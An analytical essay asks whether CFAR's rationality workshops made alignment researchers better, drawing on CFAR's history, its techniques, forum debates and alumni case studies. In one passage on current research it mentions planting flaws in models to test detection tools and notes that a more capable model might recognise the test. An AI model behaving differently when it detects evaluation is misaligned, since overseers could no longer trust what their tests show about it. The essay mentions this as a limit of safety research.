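# Does applied rationality training make better alignment researchers?

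## What CFAR taught and what it claimed for researchers

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area that has taught applied rationality since 2012. Applied rationality means practical techniques for forming accurate beliefs and acting effectively on one's goals, such as techniques for deciding how confident to be, working through a disagreement, or turning an intention into a habit. CFAR teaches these mostly at residential workshops, and people from any field can apply. It has also run programmes for people who do alignment research or might take it up. Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. CFAR came to justify much of its own work by its effect on alignment researchers.

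CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had also written a long series of essays on clear thinking. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, which quotes a New York Times article, Yudkowsky found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it. Trial "minicamps" ran in 2011 and 2012, and a MIRI progress report announced CFAR's name. By 2013 the two organisations had roughly divided the work between them. *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, describes MIRI's tactics as holding research workshops and leaving community growth to CFAR as far as possible.

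Salamon wrote in CFAR's December 2025 fundraising post that a large majority of donations between 2012 and 2020 came from donors worried about AI risk, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to help in other ways. An alumnus who commented on CFAR's 2016 announcement of its AI safety focus said that CFAR and MIRI shared staff and office space. Praise from either organisation for the other is therefore not independent.

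### Inside a mainline workshop

CFAR's general course, the mainline workshop, has kept nearly the same format throughout. About 25 participants arrive at a large house on a Wednesday evening and leave on Sunday night or Monday morning. CFAR warns applicants to expect shared bedrooms, common meals, and more than 12 hours a day of classes and conversation. About a dozen staff and volunteers also attend. Staff usually split the participants into three classes of about eight, and participants do much of the practice in pairs. They take home a 200-page handbook and get four coaching calls afterwards.

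The median participant is 25. Everyone has a short admissions interview, and most people pay. The price was $3,900 in the years up to 2020. When CFAR announced new workshops in September 2025, it was between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on income, with financial aid for some.

The hours outside class are part of the design. Salamon says that the staff tuned the workshops to help people make friends, and that guests became able, at least briefly, to reconsider things they had taken for granted, including their career paths. This makes it hard to say what "the training" was. If a physicist goes home after four days and starts reading about AI safety, the cause may be a technique taught in class or a dinner conversation with somebody from MIRI, and measuring the outcome months later would not distinguish between them.

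### The techniques

CFAR drew its material from psychology, behavioural economics, case studies of effective people, and its staff's attempts to solve their own problems. It revised each class after trying it on participants. Six techniques recur in the evidence about researchers.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. About 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated person holds with 70% confidence prove true. A researcher can practise calibration by writing down, before each experiment, how likely the expected result is, and checking the record after fifty experiments. Such records are commonly scored with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 90% to a result that failed scores 0.81 on that prediction, and someone who gave 50% scores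 0.25. A good score takes knowledge as well as calibration, since a person who says 50% about everything can be well calibrated but uninformative. CFAR summed up its 2016 plans as "Brier-boosting, not Signal-boosting", meaning that it wanted to make people more accurate rather than spread a message. A commenter objected that the Brier score handles small probabilities badly. If an unlikely event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.98 and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance scores just under 1.00, though the second was far more wrong. A logarithmic score penalizes the second forecaster much more heavily, which matters in a field that argues about rare catastrophes.

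In debugging, a term taken from programming, participants list their "bugs", meaning anything in their life or work that goes less well than it could, and work through them with set techniques, often with a partner. A doctoral student might list "I put off writing up negative results" and discover through a partner's questions that they do so because they fear one supervisor's reaction. At the November 2025 workshop, participants spent three and a half hours of the fourth day on a similar exercise called "Questing". In blocks of about ten minutes, one person, the hero, worked on whatever they liked, and the other, the sidekick, helped as the hero directed.

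Double crux is a method for working through disagreements in which both sides look for a claim that would change each one's mind, then argue about that claim instead of the original one. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a tool for inspecting AI models deserves another year of work. They might find that both would switch sides depending on whether the tool can find a flaw that a colleague has planted, which they can then test. CFAR treated double crux as a skill made up of smaller ones. It reported that a dozen mentors spent a weekend in January 2019 generating disagreements, searching for cruxes, paraphrasing each other, and practising "operationalization", which means restating a vague claim so that somebody could check it.

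Goal factoring breaks an activity into the goals it serves and then looks for better ways to meet each. Salamon's announcement of the 2025 workshops applies it to the workshops themselves. People who want to boost a rationality movement could start a local meetup instead, those who want a break could go camping with friends, and those who want truer beliefs could review their progress in writing every week or month. A researcher who dreads a weekly reading group might notice that it serves two goals, keeping up with the literature and seeing colleagues, and that a shared list of summaries and a lunch would serve both.

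A trigger-action plan, or TAP, links a specific cue to a specific action, such as "when a result surprises me, I run it again before I tell anyone." CFAR says that TAPs emerged from, and are broadly similar to, the if-then plans that psychologists call "implementation intentions". Focusing, a technique from the psychologist and philosopher Eugene Gendlin, involves attending to a vague, partly bodily sense that something is off and trying out descriptions until one fits. For example, a researcher uneasy about an experiment might reject "the sample is too small" and then recognise "the comparison is unfair" as the real worry.

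None of the six is specific to AI. The usual pitch is also general. As a participant recounts it in *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop*, tools exist for having accurate beliefs, and accurate beliefs help people achieve their goals. For the pitch to apply to research, a habit practised on procrastination or a career decision must also carry over to mathematics and machine learning, and last once the participant returns to ordinary work.

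### The programmes for people interested in AI

CFAR's AI-focused programmes combined these techniques with technical material and selected participants more narrowly. The longest-running was the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which first ran for almost three weeks in July 2015. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the second round, a 16-day event for 14 people who ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors. It opened with a four-day CFAR retreat, followed by a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda, three days of joint work on research topics, and three days of other activities, including forecasting practice and one-on-one meetings with MIRI researchers. CFAR's standard material therefore took up about a third of the working days.

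CFAR ran the AI Summer Fellows Program in September 2017, although MIRI did not need a programme that year. CFAR explained in its review of the year that it wanted to keep getting better at helping people tackle AI risk. MIRI rejoined as a partner in 2018. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open* describes that year's programme as free, 18 days long and open to 20 to 24 people, with crash courses in subjects including decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or refuted). In 2019 the programme went back to its old name and took 31 mathematicians, programmers and researchers.

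AI Risk for Computer Scientists, or AIRCS, was shorter and ran far more often. MIRI and CFAR started it in February 2018 and held eight workshops that year. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, each lasted four days and mixed discussion of AI risk with rationality material "loosely similar" to CFAR's own. The organisers paid for everything, including flights from anywhere in the world, and recruited from communities whose style of thinking they judged suitable, such as functional programmers. Cohorts had about 15 people, fewer than at a mainline workshop, to allow more one-to-one conversation. The last AIRCS workshops took place in late 2019 and early 2020.

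CFAR for Machine Learning researchers was a one-time experiment in September 2016, funded by a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It consisted of most of a standard workshop, followed by a day of discussion about alignment. The Workshop on AI Safety Strategy focused more on planning work on AI risk than on technical research.

Price affected who attended. Mainline workshops had to attract people who would pay, and their fees covered part of CFAR's other costs. Free programmes let the organisers choose the participants. Salamon, who was appealing for donations at the end of 2017, said such programmes "can target high-impact AI stuff". One would therefore expect a high rate of later AI safety work among their alumni even if the classes had done nothing.

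### From 2012 to 2026

CFAR (2025) counts about 60 immersive workshops between 2012 and early 2020. The number of new alumni rose from 167 in 2016 to 275 in 2017, just after CFAR announced its focus on AI safety. It justified that focus by arguing that the field lacked good collective thinking more than it lacked supporters. According to LessWrong's *Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, the participant handbook became publicly available in January 2020. Then the pandemic stopped the workshops, CFAR announced a sabbatical in June, and Salamon changed her mind about much of what the organisation had been doing, which CFAR's website calls "narrative bankruptcy".

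CFAR was mostly quiet for the next five years. It ran free experimental workshops in Prague in 2022, and in June 2025 several instructors taught a mini-workshop at a summer camp. Kingsley (2025) writes in *Experimental Mini-Workshop (June 2025)* that the mini-workshop began as a plan for one person to teach a few classes. CFAR held a mainline workshop in California on 5–9 November 2025, which it noted was the first since 2022. Another ran near Austin, Texas, in January 2026. In June 2026 CFAR announced one more, for 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area.

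Salamon says the new workshops are roughly two-thirds classic content and one-third new, and that their instructors now work very part-time. Almost everything known about CFAR's effect on researchers concerns the older workshops. CFAR's website gives a figure of 1,317 workshop alumni, while Salamon's figure of about 1,900 includes guests at any programme of four and a half days or longer.

### Three different claims

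People who say that CFAR helped alignment research may mean that its training helped researchers do better work on a given problem, that it helped them choose better problems, or that it brought people into the field who would not otherwise have come.

CFAR and MIRI have made all three claims, sometimes together. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* (2019) promised to build "generative research skill", which concerns capability, and under the same heading described the sort of thinker who can "locate a good question", which concerns direction. MIRI's *February 2017 newsletter* (2017) pointed readers to "researcher origin stories", which concern entry, and to other cases in which the workshops had greatly helped MIRI's work. The recap of the 2016 programme separates the claims more clearly than most. It reports that the 2015 round had yielded one full-time and two part-time MIRI researchers,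 then adds that the primary focus is on problem-solving skills and mathematical intuition. The staff also had different aims. Leah, an instructor for a year, described the job to outsiders as teaching "defensive driving for your brain", but recalls that some colleagues were there because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

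Each claim is about how a person's outcome differs from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to them without the training. Nobody can observe the counterfactual directly, so the best substitute is a group of similar people who did not attend, ideally qualified applicants who lost a lottery for places. Without such a group, differences that existed before the training can be mistaken for its results, which is called a selection effect. This is a clear concern with CFAR because it recommends its workshops to "people at times of transition", including those thinking of leaving their careers. Many of them would have changed course that year without attending a workshop.

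Better research from people who were going to do research anyway would be good evidence that the training improves capability. A study could admit by lottery half of the applicants who already work on alignment, then have judges who don't know who attended rate the research both halves produce over the next two years. Tests of a single skill are easier to run. If alumni became better calibrated than the applicants the lottery turned away, that would show that the classes taught something, but not whether better calibration improves alignment research.

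Measuring whether the training improved the direction of people's research would require a record of what they planned to work on before they came and what they worked on afterwards. Someone would also have to judge which problem was better, and that is the hard part. The 2019 programme included a grounding in MIRI's perspective on AI safety, so whether a move towards MIRI's problems counts as progress or a loss depends on whether the judge agrees with MIRI's approach. Later results can help settle that disagreement, but they take years to arrive.

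Entry is the easiest of the three to count, but it is also the easiest to overcount. CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019) reports that eight AIRCS alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since February 2018, and that roughly half of them said the workshops had played a substantial role. That is about four people, out of what was probably well over a hundred participants. Four could still be a good result, since the field was small and one strong researcher can matter a great deal. But the figure depends on what the alumni believe they would have done without the workshops, and someone who would have found the same job eight months later may sincerely credit the workshop with their whole career. A better estimate would also need the number of equally able programmers who applied, were turned away, and took such jobs over the same eighteen months, which is missing.

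## The argument that clear thinking limits alignment research

In 2016 Anna Salamon, one of CFAR's co-founders, explained why CFAR should concentrate on people who work on AI risk. Salamon (2016), in *Why CFAR's Mission?*, set out most of the reasoning in January, and CFAR's announcement that December gave the shorter version. Put together, the argument runs:

1. Poor reasoning, especially among people trying to think together, holds back AI safety more than a shortage of people who endorse it.
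2. People can learn to reason better, and others can teach them.
3. Recruiting people who already reason well will not fill the gap, because too few of them exist.
4. So CFAR should teach the relatively small number of people who work on the problem or soon might.

This argument rests on the view that making AI safe is an unsolved research problem. A vaccination campaign can succeed by spreading what experts already know, but Salamon thought that nobody in 2016 had opinions about AI safety that would solve the problem if everyone adopted them. If so, ten people who can find the mistake in a plan are more useful than a thousand who have been persuaded to follow it.

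Salamon illustrated the point with floors. Getting one floor swept takes someone who sweeps well, while getting 250 swept takes someone energetic who notices what is going wrong and speeds up. Nobody could sweep 10^25 floors by being good at sweeping, so the only hope is a method no one has thought of, and finding it probably takes accurate beliefs about how the world works. Salamon thought AI risk resembled the 10^25 floors. Ben Pace, commenting on the essay, accepted that familiar solutions would not scale, but asked which concrete rationality skill would help with a problem of that size, and how. His request is fair, because the example shows that very hard problems need new ideas, but not that calibration or double crux produces them.

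Salamon argued that recruiting won't be enough because anyone with enough skill, competence and concern would already have found their way to the most important problems, so there can be no more such people than the small number already working on them. A commenter objected that having a large effect on the world also takes luck and a knack for persuading people who aren't thinking carefully. Another replied that if luck matters, the world needs more skilled people, so that some of them get lucky. That reply supports recruiting as much as it supports training. Salamon's inference also fails if capable people had never heard of AI risk, or had considered it and disagreed. Salamon said she herself had come across the idea of existential risk partly through luck.

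### Why alignment might depend on it more than other fields

In most fields, outside feedback corrects bad thinking. A commenter on Salamon's follow-up post, *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* (2016), pointed out that anyone can look up the global average temperature, and that a campaigner who hasn't secured a single warhead in ten years knows the campaign is failing. Someone trying to reduce AI risk has no such measure. *Eli's shortform feed* makes the same complaint about existential risk in general, saying that the goal is too far removed from feedback for anyone, including yourself, to hold you accountable.

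Agreed methods also protect people from their own errors. Doctors who run a drug trial assign patients at random, so their hopes for the drug can't influence who gets it. Alignment researchers in 2016 had no comparable methods, and disagreed even about whether to prove theorems about idealised agents or run experiments on existing systems.

Much of the debate concerned systems that nobody had built, so it relied on long chains of argument. If an argument has five independent steps, each 80% likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. Someone who finds every step "probably right" may well treat the conclusion as probably right too, and they can't run an experiment that would reveal the mistake.

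CFAR made the case for training more strongly when it applied for money. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces CFAR's summary of a project for which the Future of Life Institute recommended $111,757. According to the summary, even people with very high IQs have biases that are especially likely to affect their judgment about alignment, and leaders of the field had found practice at overcoming such biases crucial to progress. CFAR was describing its own usefulness as an applicant, and it had ties to the funder. A commenter on the follow-up post credited two workshop alumni, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, with helping to found the institute.

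As an example of such a bias, one commenter imagined AI researchers dismissing the risk because accepting it would mean their own work was dangerous. Another said that a safety researcher has a motive to keep believing in the risk, because without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". Both biases are plausible, but neither commenter had evidence of how common they are. If both are common, the field does need people who can notice their own motives, including the people who teach the classes.

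### Having ideas and judging them

In a comment on CFAR's December announcement, Alyssa Vance doubted that people around CFAR lacked judgment. Vance recalled a friend who proposed founding a country in Antarctica by hauling nuclear power plants there and melting the ice. Vance thought the plan was stupid, because the warm air would rise and pull in cold air. But about six months later, the same friend thought of a profitable business and started it. Vance guessed that few people in CFAR's circle would have proposed the Antarctic plan, because they hadn't practised having ideas like that.

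John Maxwell agreed, and added that a community that criticises bad ideas harshly will hear fewer ideas of any sort. In CFAR's discussion thread, a sceptic replied that somebody has to evaluate all these hypotheses, and asked whether the right answer would be easier to find among five candidates or five million. Maxwell preferred five million, arguing that a check of a few seconds can rule out most of them and leave time to test the rest properly. The sceptic answered that a quick plausibility check would once have ruled out the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun.

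The sceptic's example suggests that idea generation and judgment depend on each other. Unusual ideas are useful only to someone who can tell the true ones from the false ones with little effort. Salamon raised part of this problem in January, when she warned that training only for accurate beliefs would produce people who can nitpick incorrect statements but don't create anything. Still, of the six techniques that recur in the evidence about researchers, calibration and double crux are for evaluating claims, and none is mainly for producing new hypotheses about the world. Goal factoring comes closest, but the ideas it produces are mostly about one's own life.

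### What is scarce in 2026

Much alignment research now consists of experiments on existing models. A researcher can plant a flaw in a model, give the model to a colleague, and find out within a week whether the colleague's tool detects the flaw. Arguments about hypothetical systems lacked this kind of feedback, so its availability weakens, but does not remove, the case that alignment depends unusually heavily on unaided reasoning. Researchers still have to judge whether a result applies beyond the experiment, because a tool that finds planted flaws may miss flaws that arise in some other way, or may fail on a more capable model that recognises the test.

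AI also does a growing share of the experimental work, which increases the value of better thinking. If a researcher spends two weeks choosing a project and 18 weeks carrying it out, a course that halved the time spent choosing would raise output by about 5%. If AI cut the 18 weeks to two, the same course would raise output by a third.

Suppose training helps a researcher choose better projects, rather than choose faster, and raises the share worth doing from one in five to one in four. The researcher then completes 25% more worthwhile projects, with or without AI, but a bad choice wastes four weeks with AI instead of 20 without it. When experiments take so little time, running one often makes more sense than thinking hard about whether to run it. Automation therefore raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers the value of others.

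AI can now supply Maxwell's five million candidates too, and people would be left with the judging only if they were better at it. On TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, an AI model chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did. But a benchmark needs tasks that somebody can score, and nobody can yet score whether a line of research will matter for systems that don't exist. Human judgment seems likely to stay scarce for longest on questions like that, where people can only weigh one opinion against another. A course would also be hardest to design for those questions, because neither the teacher nor the student can check the answer.

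The bottleneck may be something other than reasoning. A contributor to *lc's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that political will is "currently the main bottleneck" and complains that the press mostly failed to register a recent AI incident. If that's right, the number of people who take AI risk seriously matters more than Salamon allowed when she ranked it below the quality of their thinking.

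Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that the fundamental danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would confer, whether or not it escapes human control, and that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If so, choosing what to work on matters more than skill at the work, which partly supports Salamon's case. But training could also do harm if it made alignment researchers more productive without changing what they work on.

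### Learning to think without feedback

The lack of feedback in alignment makes good thinking valuable but also hard to learn. A commenter on CFAR's announcement noted that people get very little information from reality about how well they think. Unlike weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, an alignment researcher may keep a bad habit of thought for a whole career.

Salamon's reasons for believing that thinking can be taught come mostly from fields with good feedback. Mathematics students acquire a "mathematical maturity" that goes beyond the theorems they know, and programmers learn an eighth language much faster than their first. In these fields, a teacher can point to the gap in a faulty proof, and a broken program crashes. Salamon also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's training for forecasters, which she thought seemed to work. His students soon find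 out whether their predictions were right. She was struck by how much Tetlock's advice, Yudkowsky's essays and the contents of a typical business degree overlapped. The overlap is some evidence that the advice is sound, but it also suggests that people can get a fair amount of it without applied rationality training.

The obvious way round the problem is to practise on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over. Vance asked for examples of both stages, comparing CFAR to a teacher of bridge-building whose students should have built models out of sticks and, eventually, some real bridges. Salamon had plenty of examples of practice exercises. Participants estimated how many minutes they would spend commuting in the next year, or looked for the crux of a disagreement about how many barrels of oil the world sold in 1970. For larger problems she had "not much to point to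 as yet", and she knew of no notable discoveries by alumni. CFAR was less than four years old at the time, so this does not count heavily against it. Another commenter, who had taken CFAR training, said that the useful things they learned were almost all about getting things done, and that little of it helped in finding out what was true.

Teachers need feedback as much as students do. Longterm Wiki summarises a later post in which Salamon concluded that CFAR had fallen short because simulating the teaching of rationality is easier and more immediately rewarding than developing and testing techniques that work. This is plausible, because participants thank the instructor for an enjoyable class the same weekend, but if the class improves somebody's research, the instructor may hear about it three years later or never.

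Some people doubted that the intended students needed rationality training. A commenter on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety* argued that anyone likely to affect AI safety must know a lot about AI, and that learning so much already takes a fair amount of rationality. The commenter thought domain knowledge matters more than general thinking skill, and that if AI safety raises philosophical questions, AI experts should work with philosophers, much as people from different fields work together on medical ethics.

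Someone answered with a story about Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman was writing a school course on judgment and decision-making with a team of experts. After a year, the members estimated that they needed about two more years. Then one member recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on anyway and took eight years to finish.

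The story shows that experts can fail to apply their expertise to their own plans, but not that they ignored a bias they already knew about, because Kahneman identified the planning fallacy only later, partly as a result of this episode. It is still a problem for anyone who sells training, since the team had the relevant statistics and carried on anyway. One commenter concluded that rationality teachers therefore can't improve anyone. Another called this too strong, since knowing about a fallacy might make people less prone to it without making them immune. A third said that if CFAR could reliably reduce the planning fallacy, it could make a fortune from software companies. Schedule overruns are easy to measure, so software companies would have been a good place to test whether the training works.

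The training may also reach people with less to gain, because those who apply for help with their reasoning already suspect that it needs work, and those who most need help may never suspect it. But people who want to reason well can still do it badly and benefit from training, which weakens this objection. Inviting researchers and paying their expenses, as CFAR and MIRI did, might widen the pool a little, though people still had to want to come.

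### A school that has already reached a conclusion

Many supporters wanted CFAR to stay "cause-neutral", teaching people to think without favouring any one problem for them to work on. The most forceful objection to giving this up came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the 2011 minicamps. The lawyer argued that if the staff believe AI risk matters most, and work and spend their evenings mainly with people who agree, they will be tempted to discover and promote only methods of reasoning that support that belief. Students would then learn the methods best suited to reaching one conclusion, which may not be the best methods overall.

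No one needs to be dishonest for this to happen. Suppose instructors try two versions of a class, and more participants decide to work on AI risk after one of them. Instructors who are sure that AI risk is the top priority will naturally think this version taught better reasoning. After twenty such revisions, they have a course that persuades people to work on AI risk, and they sincerely believe it teaches clear thinking.

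The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run seminars for AI researchers and suggested it spend about half its effort on them. But the lawyer argued that spending all of its effort this way would increase AI risk, because CFAR would miss techniques that people with other interests would have invented. One defender replied that people can plan together better when they all know that everyone present is dedicated to AI safety. That shared knowledge may help coordination, but it could weaken reasoning, because doubts are harder to voice when everybody counts on everybody else's commitment.

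Salamon replied by promising that CFAR would give students all the information they would want, even if staff thought it misleading or likely to lead to the "wrong" conclusion. CFAR would also introduce them to skilled thinkers regardless of those thinkers' beliefs, and do nothing that would work less well if students knew the reasoning behind it. The last promise is the most demanding, since instructors would break it by keeping a class because it wins converts. But the staff would have been judging their own compliance, with the same biases that worried the lawyer. A simple check would be to ask participants about AI risk before and after a workshop. If the workshop trains only reasoning, some people should leave less worried than they arrived, and arguments like Nielsen's should persuade some alignment researchers that they should do something else.

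The dispute has since come up again in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how to do the most good. *The soul of EA is in trouble* challenges measuring success by career changes into AI, arguing that how people reach their decisions matters too. CFAR now makes a more modest case. Its *Mission* lists AI alongside bioengineered weapons and climate change, and describes a place where "rationality geeks" can trade notes about how their minds work.

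### What four days can do

Even if clear thinking is what alignment most needs, and even if people can learn it, a short workshop might not be the way to teach it. A commenter asked Salamon why CFAR didn't offer weekly classes, videos or software instead. She answered that it had tried one-hour and three-hour classes, day-long events and workshops of various lengths. People who came to multi-day residential events were far more likely to give high scores when asked how glad they were to have come. They also seemed to her to absorb the material more deeply, with no emails to answer and more freedom to question how they worked and lived.

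The scores measure satisfaction, which is a poor guide to learning. Another commenter found it odd that a community keen on spaced practice (studying a little at a time over weeks, which helps people remember) would support what looked like a crash course. Salamon pointed to the follow-up calls and weekly practice sessions for alumni, and agreed that she would choose a different format for memorising facts. But she said nothing else CFAR had tried seemed to work as well for teaching ways of thinking.

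Her own comparisons suggest the opposite. Students acquire mathematical maturity by working through hundreds of marked problems over years, not in a long weekend. If clear thinking develops the same way, a workshop could at most start people practising, and its effect on alignment research would depend mainly on what they did in the months afterwards.

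## What researchers who credited CFAR said

In January 2017, a month after announcing its focus on AI safety, CFAR (2017) published case studies of 13 alumni whose careers it thought it had influenced. Five did research with MIRI, four were building an online discussion platform called Arbital, and the other four worked elsewhere. Six of the 13 did technical research on AI safety.

CFAR interviewed 22 alumni in 2017 for a wider survey, but it chose the subjects of the case studies because they were already doing work relevant to existential risk. They agreed to take part, and CFAR invited other interested alumni to get in touch. It wanted to know how the subjects thought CFAR "and the surrounding community" had influenced their path, and what they guessed would have happened otherwise. CFAR did not include its interview questions, and it wrote the profiles itself, mostly in the third person,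 so readers often can't tell whether a phrase came from the researcher or from CFAR.

### How they came to work on alignment

Benya Fallenstein had collaborated with MIRI while studying at the University of Vienna, and MIRI had discussed hiring her full-time. She hesitated because leaving her doctoral programme felt impossible, for reasons she struggled to explain. Shortly after a CFAR workshop in July 2013, she talked it over with a CFAR staff member, using techniques such as goal factoring, and worked out what bothered her about leaving. She decided that the problems were fixable and planned a move that met her needs. She became MIRI's first major research hire after it decided to focus on technical work, and later led its research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners.

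Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the case studies, traced his job to Fallenstein's. MIRI took him on in 2014, after he attended one of its research workshops, because she asked after him. He thought it would have taken him at least a couple more years to get involved without her. If he was right, one conversation about a doctoral programme helped MIRI get both a lead researcher and a director. But he may have needed MIRI's workshop just as much. If both were necessary, each gets full credit for his career, and adding those credits together would count his career more than once.

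Patrick LaVictoire attended a CFAR workshop in 2012, when he was torn between academia and data science. He said that he left academia for Silicon Valley with the help of goal factoring and Internal Family Systems, a form of therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts with different aims. The workshop also deepened his existing connections with people around MIRI, and he later attended MIRI's workshops and co-wrote a paper before joining in 2015. He guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

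Jessica Taylor was already part of the Bay Area rationality community when she came to a workshop in January 2015. Her default plan was to do machine learning research at Google and hope it would have some effect on AI safety. She spent much of the workshop thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking to participants and staff, and decided to work at MIRI. She thought she would probably have joined later anyway, and put the chance that she never would have at between 10% and 50%.

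Scott Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems as a mathematics student before he attended the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran and MIRI funded. He had a year of his doctorate left and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. He left the programme committed to MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months. He credited the people around him with getting him excited about MIRI and encouraging him to graduate at an unusual time. He guessed that he would otherwise most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoctoral position.

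Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, attended the same programme. He was already interested in AI safety but had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute. The programme convinced him that he didn't need to wait for permission, and he began assisting with Garrabrant's research. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists him among that year's research hires.

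Victoria Krakovna is the only one of the six who had given AI safety little thought before attending. She went to a trial workshop in the summer of 2011, moved to Boston that autumn for her doctorate, and got in touch with people she had met at the workshop. They drew her into the local rationality community, where conversations led her to take the risk from AI more seriously. In 2013 she helped start a group house, where she met two visitors, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who would later found the Future of Life Institute with her and others. She met the leaders of the AI company DeepMind at the institute's 2015 conference and later joined DeepMind's safety team.

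Krakovna thought she would have been less likely to get so involved in the community without CFAR, and less likely to work on AI safety without the community. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* page, she credits the community and the institute's events but doesn't mention CFAR. The two accounts are compatible, since CFAR claimed only an early role in a long chain of events.

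### How they said it changed their research

Soares estimated that gains in personal efficacy from contact with CFAR accounted for 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output. He gave the example of double crux, which he thought had helped researchers work together. His estimate excludes any credit to CFAR for bringing the researchers to MIRI.

Taylor thought that CFAR, including its alumni events and network, had made her 15 to 20% more productive. She listed several things that had improved, including her ability to notice problems with her motivation and to work out what she actually thought. She said that when she gets stuck in her research, she tries Focusing by asking herself "Why do I even think this is possible?" and following the thoughts and intuitions that emerge. This often helps her start making progress again.

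Garrabrant said he spent more time reflecting on how he did research and had formed long-term collaborations with people he would not otherwise have approached. He also said he had found a new way to think about a research question by using internal double crux, in which a person applies double crux to two of their own conflicting views. Benson-Tilsen credited CFAR with techniques such as trigger-action plans and with a habit of examining how he worked. He said a better view of the big picture had been essential to his work on AI safety.

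| Researcher | Quality or amount of research | Choice of research problem | Entry into the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallenstein | | | Overcame her reluctance to leave her doctorate |
| LaVictoire | | | Chance of working at MIRI rose from 30% to 60% |
| Taylor | 15–20% more productive | | 10–50% chance of never joining MIRI otherwise |
| Garrabrant | More reflection, new collaborations, a new approach to one question | | Joined about half a year sooner |
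| Benson-Tilsen | Better techniques and a better view of the big picture | Possibly, through the big picture | Started without waiting several years |
| Krakovna | | Changed her doctoral project | More likely to work on AI safety |

All six described a career decision, and three also said CFAR had improved their research. There is little evidence about how CFAR affected their choice of research direction. Krakovna changed project and adviser in the fourth year of her doctorate and thought CFAR's way of thinking had contributed. She believed the change helped her finish at least a year sooner, but she chose the new project because it suited her interests. None of the six described moving from one alignment problem to a better one because of something they learned in a class.

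A new recruit can still change what an organisation works on. Soares guessed that MIRI would probably have had no machine learning agenda without Taylor, who led it. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports less progress on that agenda than expected. In 2017 MIRI cut the work back because it seemed less tractable than other research, and the people doing it moved on. Most alignment research now concerns machine learning systems, so MIRI may have given up too early. Either way, it would have been hard to tell in January 2017 whether the workshop that brought Taylor to MIRI had improved MIRI's direction.

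### What the figures add up to

MIRI had six research fellows, so 5 to 10% of its output equals the work of 0.3 to 0.6 researchers. Taylor's estimate is consistent with this. If CFAR raised her output by 15 to 20%, it accounted for about 13 to 17% of her new output (0.15/1.15 to 0.20/1.20). If she did a sixth of the team's work, CFAR needed to account for only about 3 to 9% of the other five fellows' output, on average, to give Soares's 5 to 10%. The agreement is weak confirmation because the two worked together and may have discussed CFAR's effect.

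By LaVictoire's percentages, 60 of 100 people in his position would join MIRI with CFAR, and 30 would join without it. If CFAR deterred nobody who would otherwise have joined, 30 of those 60 would join because of CFAR. LaVictoire did join, so CFAR gets credit for half of one hire. In general, the share is (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ is the chance of joining with CFAR and p₀ the chance without it. The result depends heavily on p₀, which nobody observed. If p₀ was really 45%, the credit falls to a quarter of a hire.

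By the same formula, credit shrinks along a chain like Krakovna's, because two fairly large effects in a row can produce a modest one. She gave no numbers, but suppose the workshop raised her chance of joining the Boston community from 50% to 80%, and joining raised her chance of working on AI safety from 10% to 50%. Her overall chance of working on AI safety would then have risen from 30% to 42%, which gives CFAR 29% of the credit.

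Taylor's estimate that she might never have joined adds another 0.1 to 0.5 of a hire. This brings the total for her and LaVictoire to between 0.6 and 1.0 of a researcher, compared with 0.3 to 0.6 from making the whole team more effective. The total leaves out Fallenstein, for whom nobody gave a figure, and the half-year that Garrabrant saved. If we take these estimates at face value, CFAR helped MIRI more by bringing in researchers than by making them better at research.

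This comparison assumes nobody else would have taken the jobs. Soares thought MIRI was so short of talent from 2013 to 2016 that losing a researcher would most likely have meant a smaller team. MIRI's records give this some support. MIRI won a $75,000 grant for a project with a new postdoctoral researcher, then cancelled it because it couldn't fill the position in time. If somebody almost as good had been available, half a hire would be worth only half the difference in value between the two people.

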